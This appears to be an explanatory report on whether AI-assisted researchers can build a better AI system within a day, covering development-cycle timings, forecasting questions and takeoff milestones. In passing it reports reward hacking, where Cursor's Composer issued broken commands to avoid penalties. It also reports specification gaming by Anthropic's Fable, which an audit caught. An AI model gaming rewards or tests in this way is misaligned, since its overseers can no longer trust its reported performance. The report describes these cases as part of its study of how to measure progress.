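# Can AI-assisted researchers build a better AI system within a day? Measures and milestones for automated AI research

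## What it means to build a better AI system within a day

AI research and development (AI R&D) means making new AI systems and improving existing ones. Most of the relevant systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Developers now also use these models to help build new ones. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But writing code is only one part of building a new model, and it is much harder to tell how much AI development as a whole has sped up. One demanding test is whether researchers working with AI can build a better AI system within a day.

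The answer depends on what "system", "better" and "build" mean. A "system" may be a scaffold (the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions), a small model trained from scratch, an existing model after further training, or a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models at a given date. "Better" may mean a higher score on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems), faster training, or broad ability. "Build" may mean only the final computer run, or also all the work that leads up to it. People who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers if they have different systems in mind or start counting the time at different points.

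Whether a better AI system can be built within a day depends on what "build" includes. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on teaching models safe behaviour, one run of fine-tuning (a short further training on example answers) took about an hour and a half on a four-chip workstation. The model had four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All the work for the paper took roughly 15 days of computing on the same workstation.

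"Better" is no easier to define. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, scores 96.2 on a benchmark of mathematics problems, up from 49.2 for its predecessor, OLMo 2. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model scores lower, at 30.9 compared with 37.2. Most users would call the newer model better, but someone who wanted answers to trivia questions might not. A successor is therefore a new system that does better than the one before it *on a stated measure*, and a claim to have built one means little without that measure.

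### The development cycle

The development cycle runs from a research idea to a finished new system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A large model then needs a full-scale training run, followed by tests and release.

The cycle begins with human labour. Someone has to suspect, for example, that a different mixture of training data might help, and decide to spend computing time on that idea before twenty others. Skill at making these choices is called research taste. AI systems can contribute to this work. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing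 goals.

Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. This too is labour, and AI agents (models in a scaffold that carry out many steps on their own towards a goal) now do much of it. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had already identified coding and debugging as the tasks most open to acceleration.

Once the code is running, the team has to wait for results. A trial may take minutes on a small model and days on a larger one, and writing code faster does not shorten it. People still have to watch the long runs for signs of failure. Developers keep the waits short by trying ideas on small models first, but small models often score no better than chance on hard tests. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used substitute measures, such as the probability that a small model assigns to the text of the correct answer, which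 can show progress before test scores improve. The team then has to interpret the results, which often leads to a new idea and starts the process again.

The next step is the full-scale run. It starts with pretraining, the long first training on large amounts of data, followed by post-training, which is shorter and shapes the model's abilities and behaviour. Developers often report how much money the run cost. Ettinger and colleagues instead reported that it took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

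Pretraining and its two short follow-up stages took about 47 of those days. Post-training took the other nine, much of it spent on repetition. For the fine-tuning stage, the team ran four versions side by side for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes as it learns), then spent about 12 hours evaluating them and choosing among them. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. It ran for about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to unstable machines.

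Even the 56 days exclude the earlier research, in which the team worked out its recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer before quickly applying it to the large one. The count also ends at evaluation, and the research organisation Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement.

Most of the labour comes early in the cycle and most of the waiting comes late, but engineers can shorten the wait. Better engineering made the Olmo team's reinforcement learning four times faster. AI help with code can indirectly shorten a training run by making it more efficient.

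### Four kinds of system

A scaffold is the quickest of the four to change because the model inside it stays the same. One example is CORE-Agent, which reruns the code behind published scientific papers and checks the results. In 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o inside it, CORE-Agent solved about 21.5% of the hardest problems on a benchmark of that skill, according to *Automating AI Research* by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. To improve such a scaffold, a researcher might rewrite its instructions or add a tool, then repeat the test. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, lists scaffolding among the improvements that need no large experiments. Because there is no training run, a round of changes should take hours or days, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

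By March 2026, a small model on a par with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could be trained from scratch in about two hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. Finding an improvement takes longer than one training run. That same month Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described leaving an AI agent to work for two days on the code that trains a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments, or about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that shortened training. When Karpathy made the same changes to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

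"Better" here means that the same kind of model is ready sooner. The agent had a small, well-defined problem, with 630 lines of code and a single measure to improve. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the same tool on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain, by his own measure, after one night and 37 experiments.

The shortest published cycle for improving a commercial model is for post-training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, can release an improved version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Each round starts with billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust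 the model. Cursor then tests the new version and deploys it if it has not become noticeably worse at anything.

The gains are small, and the figures come from the company itself. In comparisons on live users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many five-hour rounds produced these results. They acknowledge that reward can diverge from quality. At one point Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the team was discarding such cases instead of penalizing them.

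The five hours also leave out the most expensive part of making the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, both start from Kimi K2.5, a model that another company, Moonshot, had already trained. Counting post-training alone as "building" takes months of Moonshot's work as given.

A frontier model has no such head start unless its developer reuses its own earlier pretraining. Large training runs have lasted up to about 90 days, as with Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 among 38 models that were in the top five by compute when released. It puts the sensible maximum at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods. These figures cover only training, not the research before it or the testing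 and release after it.

### Labour, calendar time and progress

Wall-clock time is elapsed calendar time, including nights and weekends. It differs from hours of labour and hours of computing. A thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours but only one day of wall-clock time.

Labour uplift is how many times more work people get done with AI help than without it, and it depends on which work is counted. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities, separates uplift on old tasks (how much faster people now do the work that filled their day before AI), uplift on new tasks (how much longer today's work would have taken without AI) and uplift in value. These can differ enormously. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Counted as new tasks, the fixes imply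 a huge uplift. But Anthropic would probably not have spent four years of anyone's time on them without AI, so the gain in value was smaller.

Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argues that the figure still implies a more than twofold uplift for researchers, provided a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree.

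The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI help. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI development, first estimates how long an advance would take if only humans worked on the software, and then how much calendar time it would take with AI help. If an advance that would take humans alone a year takes six months with AI, the multiplier is two. The multiplier is usually smaller than the labour uplift. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the best guess is that staff who work four times faster would make AI progress only 1.75 times faster.

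Suppose a team takes 60 days to produce a new model, spending 12 days writing code, 6 choosing ideas and studying results, and 42 waiting for experiments and training. If AI lets the team write code three times faster, coding takes 4 days and the model is finished in 52. Labour falls from 18 days to 10, a labour uplift of 1.8, but if the model is the same as before, progress is only about 1.15 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the model would still take 48 days. (The general formula is under "How short the time between AI generations can become".) The team could use the days it saves to plan better experiments, and the progress multiplier would then be higher than the 1.15 calculated from the delivery date.

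A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, but is easily mistaken for how long the model takes. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which the company compares to two or three days of human work. But a model that can handle week-long research tasks still has to wait for a training run to finish.

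### Assisted and fully automated research

In AI-assisted research, people use AI for parts of the research cycle and remain responsible for the rest, whereas in fully automated research, AI systems carry out the whole cycle. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a way to place a team in the wide range between the two. It divides a frontier company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large pieces under close direction, and at 4, it does most of the task while a person supervises. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective, but because each task is rated separately, they can describe the common case of a team that delegates nearly all its coding to AI but hardly any of its decisions.

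The extreme case is Clark's "no-human-involved AI R&D", in which an AI system could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. In 2026 he put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, and he expects to see it demonstrated first on a model below the frontier. Karpathy's experiment fell short of this, as Kahn points out, because the agent was tuning a much smaller model rather than itself.

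Automation and speed are separate matters. A fully automated laboratory could take three months over each frontier model, while a human team with good tools might improve a scaffold in an afternoon. The one-day question concerns speed and leaves room for people anywhere in the process. It has four main readings, one for each kind of system:

| System | What "better" means | What "build" covers |
|---|---|---|
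| Scaffold | A higher score on a stated benchmark with the same model inside | Idea, code changes and tests, with no training |
| Small model trained from scratch | Less training time to reach the same score, or a higher score in the same time | Idea, code changes, experiments and a full training run |
| Post-trained version of an existing model | Gains on chosen tasks without serious losses elsewhere | New data or feedback, further training and tests; earlier pretraining comes free |
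| Frontier model | Broad ability across many kinds of task | The whole development cycle, from research ideas to the finished model |

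## Questions on forecasting platforms and in expert surveys

A forecasting question about the future has to be precise enough for someone to check the answer later. Its resolution criteria specify what must happen for the answer to be yes, and who decides. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast. On Manifold, people trade answers with play money, and the price serves as the forecast. Both sites have questions about AI systems that build other AI systems, but no published question appears to set a one-day limit on building a better one, so the one-day test seems to have no community forecast. The existing questions are still worth reading closely because their writers had to define what counts as a system, as better and as building.

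### AI that builds AI

One Metaculus question resolves when an AI system exists that is capable of building, on request, a general programming system that can itself write, from scratch, a deep-learning program for transcribing speech. This is probably the question titled *When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?* Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* gives an estimate of 24 April 2028 for that title, from 627 forecasters.

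According to the background text, the question is of interest because an AI system that can design a system that designs others could presumably also design upgrades to itself, and those upgrades might follow one another quickly. But the criteria allow each new system to be worse than the one that made it. Anyone can train a speech transcriber by running a standard script of under a hundred lines on public recordings with transcripts, and a current coding model can write that script. Training a coding model first takes a great deal of computing but no new idea.

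Building to a known specification is a different skill from finding a better design. A coding model can produce any number of random network designs that run but perform badly, so the ability that the question tests would not necessarily lead to the upgrades that the background text anticipates. Some commenters argued that existing systems already met the condition. Others may have taken "from scratch" to mean a newly invented design, which would be much harder, so the community forecast may average answers to different questions.

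Other questions about AI and programming show how much the wording matters. Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) resolved on 7 July 2021, more than five years before the community's median date of November 2026. The community had put the chance of resolution before 27 March 2023 at only one in four. Either progress surprised the forecasters or the criteria were easier to meet than they had assumed. LordNPython (2023) asked about working programs of 50,000 lines or more in *When will a free and public AI be able to write*, and Metaculus annulled the question about a year later.

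The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), by the user casens, comes closest to a one-day limit. It concerns the time between weak AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence in a modest sense, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Possible answers run from less than 0.033 months (about one day) to more than 600 months.

In July 2025, the community gave a 1.2% chance of less than 0.033 months (about a day) and a 12.1% chance of more than 600 months. The median was 29.9 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about eight months to ten years. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) has a different end point, a superintelligent "oracle" that answers questions. In March 2025, its community gave a 3.1% chance of less than a day, and the median was 19.1 months.

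Neither 1.2% nor 3.1% estimates the chance of building a better AI system within a day. Two companies could reach the two milestones a day apart after years of separate work. Developers could also build a slightly better model every day and still need 30 months, or about 900 models, to get from weak AGI to superintelligence.

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* has attracted very little trading, so its prices carry little information. Its criteria are stricter, though. A single AI system must find and make a change to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (the machinery that runs a trained model) that improves its result on a standardized benchmark by at least 5%. It must do this three times in a row with no human intervention between cycles, and someone independent must verify the result. Choosing from an "improvement menu" that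 people wrote does not count. Cursor's five-hour updates to its coding model would not qualify, because engineers designed the procedure.

This wording does require the product to be better, but "5%" is ambiguous. From a score of 40%, a relative gain of 5% leads to 42%, while a gain of five percentage points leads to 45%. Neither gain is possible from 96%. The market also doesn't specify a benchmark, so a developer could choose a convenient one afterwards. There is no time limit on the cycles, so three spread over three years would count. The ban on human intervention rules out AI-assisted research, which the one-day test allows.

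Several other markets concern an AI's abilities as a researcher rather than the systems it builds. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024) defines "intern-level" machine-learning engineering as a list of tasks, such as turning a paper into a rough working program, tuning an existing model's settings and comparing two algorithms. The list excludes inventing new algorithms, complicated training across many machines and making code run faster. Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* covers everything a current AI researcher does, including brainstorming with coworkers, a requirement that one trader called a bit pointless. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* depends on what OpenAI reports under its safety framework. All three could resolve yes without anyone having built a better AI system.

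### The chance of a threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions (METR, 2025). Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast.

METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines the growth in computing with improvements in method. The growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one is the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their computing to match the newer model. This assumes they had only the algorithms of their time and about three months to adapt to the extra computing. If the newer model used twice the computing, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for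 the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

The survey's threefold acceleration is a two-year period, before 2029, in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. It would have to grow as much in an average year as it previously did in three, so the yearly growth factor would be cubed. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

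The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought that a marked speed-up in the supply of computing was unlikely and that rapid acceleration was most likely in post-training.

Participants then revised their estimates assuming that AI had reached certain levels of skill. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% and the experts' median from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups, but nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. A person who held both expert medians would have to believe either that AI was almost certain to reach this level or that reaching it would hardly affect the pace of progress. However, a group's medians need not reflect any one person's beliefs, and with eight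 experts, the median depends on just the two middle answers.

Participants learned much less from a hypothetical success on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take a person about a day. Many already expected AI to outscore people on it by 2027. One participant said the benchmark seems not to test novelty and open-ended planning, which matter for speeding up AI R&D. Under the stronger assumption that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts considered threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

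METR describes the results as only suggestive. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the terms differently. For instance, the experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

Even with a threefold acceleration, a developer that took six months to produce each generation of frontier models would still need two months, far longer than a day. Conversely, a team could improve a scaffold within a day even if overall progress stayed at its 2024 pace. The 20% and 8% are forecasts about the progress multiplier for the whole field, so they cannot be converted into a chance of passing the one-day test.

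### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. The fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, dealt with AI R&D and its effects on technology companies. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents these forecasts from it:

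| Subject | Starting point | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | Four leading models had each solved 1 of 15 problems | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires with up to one year's experience at the top 15 technology companies | 7%, down from 15% in 2023 | 7.8% at the end of 2040 |
| Valuation per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030; $32 million by the end of 2040 |
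| First time three companies with five or fewer full-time employees report valuations of $10 billion each | Not yet reached | 50% chance by the end of 2032 |
| Capacity of the world's largest class of data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

The institute reports an outcome only for the programming test. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

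However, the result depends on very few problems. GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15, while a forecast of 14% amounts to about 2. According to a comment below the institute's article, the four leading models had already solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

A later wave gives similar evidence on a different measure. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

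None of the Wave 4 forecasts in the table concerns how long a developer takes to build a successor. Scores, valuations and data centres could all grow as the panel expects, whether a new model takes three months or three days to build. These measures are indirect signs of AI R&D, chosen partly because someone can look up the answer.

When nobody can look up the answer, the institute sometimes lets the panel decide. Its question about AGI resolves yes if more than half the panelists agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This works when the question asks whether a majority will agree. But an earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days and weeks. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute presented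 as a 23% chance of that scenario. If every forecaster expected exactly 23% of the panel to pick "rapid", the chance of a majority doing so could be close to zero.

### A draft of a one-day question

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI R&D. It adds that new data may not settle the dispute over whether progress will accelerate, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works. Forecasting questions cannot remove those differences, but both sides can use them to make predictions about the same event.

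The draft here concerns a post-trained successor to a frontier model. Its numerical limits are illustrative.

*Before 1 January 2029, will a leading AI developer show that its researchers, working with AI, can build a better general-purpose model within 24 hours?*

1. A leading developer is one that, in the previous two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time.
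2. Before the clock starts, the developer gives a resolution council a sealed copy of its code, data, models and research notes. The best model in the copy, released or not, is the parent. The team may reuse the parent's weights (its trained parameters), but it may not continue a training run already under way or use an improvement that the sealed copy already contains.
3. The clock runs without a break until the team delivers a working successor. Choosing ideas, writing code, failed experiments, training and the team's own tests all count towards the 24 hours. The council's tests come afterwards.
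4. The council gives parent and successor the same 2,000 unpublished problems, 400 in each of five areas announced beforehand, with equal computing for each answer. The successor must solve at least two percentage points more overall and fall by no more than five points in any area.
5. The developer announces five attempts in advance, on five consecutive days. At least three must succeed, and each successful model becomes the parent for the next attempt.
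6. The council inspects the code and logs and disallows any gain that comes from exploiting the test.
7. The council has five members with no stake in the developer. A yes needs four votes. If no developer has succeeded by the deadline, the answer is no.

*Long list of AI questions* is the source of both the definition of a leading developer and the idea of a resolution council, a group appointed to judge questions that no public number will settle. Frontier developers keep much of their research secret, so a panel reading press releases could not tell when the work began, but a council with access to the records has a better chance.

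Using 2,000 problems limits the effect of luck on the comparison. If parent and successor are equally good but get different results on 10% of the problems, the difference in their scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about √(0.10 / 2,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A two-point gain is nearly three times that and would occur by chance roughly once in 400 attempts. On a 15-problem test, one extra correct answer raises the score by 6.7 points. Equal computing for each answer also matters, because a developer could otherwise raise the score by letting the same model work longer.

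Requiring repeated success guards against a different kind of luck. A company that tries a new idea every day for two months and succeeds once has taken two months to build a successor, even if the winning attempt took only a day. Repetition also makes secret preparation harder. A sealed copy could not reveal an idea that a researcher might have kept in her head for weeks, but it is harder to prepare three such ideas that build on one another.

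The audit is needed because AI systems sometimes meet a target as written while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Anthropic's model Fable tried to shorten the training of a small image-recognition model. The final program ran 200 times, but repeated runs alone could not distinguish real gains from false ones. An audit after the run found that part of the apparent speed-up came from gaming.

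A yes answer would not prove that AI made the difference, because a strong team might have succeeded without it. A companion question could compare randomly assigned teams. METR has piloted such a design, giving each participant eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. For the one-day question, both groups would start from the same sealed copy, with the same computing resources and a limit of 24 hours of wall-clock time.

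A no would be harder to interpret, because the draft requires a demonstration and a company might decline to give one to keep outsiders from reading its research notes. The speech-transcription question avoids this by resolving on what an AI system *could* do, but the resolver then has to guess. Under the draft, the chance of a yes is the chance that some developer makes the attempt multiplied by the chance that at least one succeeds if any try. If those are 30% and 50%, the forecast should be 15%, even though the forecaster gives even odds of success if anyone tries. A separate question on whether anyone will try would let readers tell the two probabilities apart.

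The same draft can cover other systems if its second clause is changed. For a scaffold, the team would keep the parent's weights fixed and change only the program around the model. For a frontier model built from scratch, the team could not reuse any trained weights, and pretraining, which took weeks for Olmo 3, would have to fit into the 24 hours. Cursor's five-hour updates are short enough for the draft as it stands, but the company's published figures are not enough to determine whether a single round would pass the fourth clause.

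## Milestones in the AI Futures, Cotra and Greenblatt forecasts

Many professional AI forecasters define their own milestones for automated AI R&D. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses a series of increasingly capable AI coders and researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research instead compare what a company would lose without its people with what it would lose without its AI. Only the AI Futures Project gives a speed for each milestone, so only its milestones can be converted directly into days.

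### The ladder in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published their milestones in April 2025, in the takeoff forecast that accompanies AI 2027. The first is the superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the best coder. Coding includes setting up experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, use almost the same definition but count research engineers instead of researchers, which reduces the number of agents required at any company where engineers are a minority.

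The superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for the researcher's whole job, including the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's work must be worth 4², or 16, times the best researcher's. The highest milestone, artificial superintelligence, has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

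Each rung has a progress multiplier, which here covers only software, meaning better algorithms and data, and holds the company's computing fixed.

| Rung | Median date if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | Multiplier | Time for a year of ordinary software progress | Time for six months of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 73 days | 36.5 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 14.6 days | 7.3 days |
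| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 1.5 days | 17.5 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours |

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at 5 by listing the ways very fast coding would help even though experiments still take time. The largest gain comes from concentrating computing. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the most important team could use all the chips and start each experiment as soon as the last one finished. They estimate that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They also estimate factors of 1.2 to 2 from smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from less wasted computing, and 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments. They then multiply the total by 0.8 to 1 because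 identical copies of one AI share its blind spots. The combined estimate is 5.8, and they settle on 5, which they call "just a guess".

The same method gives 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they reject as too high. They note that this result also casts some doubt on the figure of 5. For the superhuman AI researcher milestone, they rely on two other estimates, both based on small surveys.

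One of these starts from a scenario in which every researcher works 30 times faster with no extra computing, so each has a thirtieth as much computing per hour of their own work. Six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing, and the median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier developers, whose work depends more on computing, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing. That gives 30 × 0.22, or about 7. (Their formula, 0.4 raised to the power log 30 / log 10, in fact gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8.) They then multiply by 3 for 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for every worker being as good as the best, and roughly halve the total for lost diversity. The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

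The other estimate is based on answers from five current or former employees of frontier companies. They imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, and estimated how much faster overall AI progress would be. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this, because about half of current progress comes from more computing rather than better software, and then multiply by 2.5 as before, which gives 24.

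The two results are close, but both include the factor of 2.5, so an error in that factor would shift both in the same direction. The factor is based on answers from eight of the forecasters' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company whose researchers all matched its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all matched its median. Since real companies already have a mixture of researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

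The multiplier of 250 comes from the same survey, whose respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. The superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the superhuman one, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. This assumes that differences among employees of a few companies continue at the same rate beyond the best human. The final step, to 2,000, multiplies by a further 8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland chose by using their judgement to reduce a higher estimate. The evidence gets weaker with each step, and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

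### The multiplier for one generation a day

If a generation of frontier models represents six months of ordinary progress, a company would need to multiply the pace of progress by about 180 to fit it into a day. This is between the multipliers for the superhuman AI researcher (25) and the superintelligent AI researcher (250).

A multiplier of 180 is also much closer to the upper milestone in time. On the forecast's median figures, people alone would need 19 years to get from the lower milestone to the upper one. If the multiplier grows by a constant proportion with each year's worth of human-only progress, the transition takes (19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 = 0.3 years, or about 108 days, which matches the result of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The multiplier passes 180 only in the last five of those days.

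Even 180 is too low if the generation has to include everything that normally makes a new model better. Six months of ordinary progress includes the benefit of more computing, and a company cannot speed up the delivery of chips by writing better software. If computing supplies half of normal progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, software would have to supply twice as much as usual. The required multiplier would then be about 365, which is above the superintelligent researcher's. A multiplier is also a rate of progress, and a rate of 180 does not by itself mean that a finished model comes out every day. ("How short the time between AI generations can become" deals with whether such multipliers are possible despite the waiting time.)

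If "better" means only a gain that normally takes two weeks, the required multiplier falls considerably, to 14, which is lower than the superhuman AI researcher's. Someone who accepts every number in the forecast can therefore expect the first better system built in a day to come before or after that milestone, depending on how large an improvement they require.

### The automated coder

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder milestone with a new one, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition no longer requires a certain number of agents or a certain speed.

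A reader objected to the AI Futures Project that no company faces this choice, and that imagining the outcome doesn't help much because a company near the threshold would fall behind its competitors whichever option it took. Only a company far past the threshold could dismiss its engineers without harm, and by then the milestone would no longer be news. The project acknowledged these weaknesses but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

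Another reader suggested setting the milestone at the point where spending on AI reaches a certain share of payroll. Outsiders could check this more easily, but it depends on prices. If the price of AI halved and the company used the same amount, it would appear further from the milestone. A company could learn more by withdrawing AI from a few teams for a month and giving a few projects to agents alone, but this would not show how the whole company would manage without AI or without human staff.

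The vagueness also affects the forecasts. In spring 2026, the project's model gave June 2028 for the automated coder with Kokotajlo's settings and November 2029 with Lifland's. Lifland traced most of the gap to their different views of what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo thought a time horizon (covered in "Research-engineering tests with a time limit") of one year at an 80% success rate would be enough, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. That disagreement accounted for 14 months of the gap, and their different estimates of how fast time horizons were growing accounted for four.

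The project has since reworded the superhuman AI researcher in the same way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 25 for the older definition, with its 30-fold numbers and speed, and a company could meet the new definition with a much lower multiplier.

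### Cotra's adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra applies a similar comparison to whole sectors of the economy. If people stopped all farm work, output would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters need people to run them. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she defines adequacy as the point when this loss first drops below 100%. In AI research, adequacy means that AI systems could make some progress, however slow, with no people involved.

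Parity comes when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people, though people may still be better at many important tasks. Supremacy comes when removing the people would speed progress up. AI has already reached this stage in chess, where a human partner only hinders the program.

The two losses do not have to add up to 100%. A farm might lose over 90% of its output without its machines, and would lose all of it without its workers. Similarly, AI could already be doing most of the work at a laboratory that has not even reached adequacy.

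Cotra thought that AI research had probably not yet reached adequacy, because teams of agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been shocked to learn that it had. Nobody is likely to notice when it does, because no company would hand its research to systems barely able to continue it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The last gap is short because, at parity, millions of AI researchers would be at work instead of today's thousands of people.

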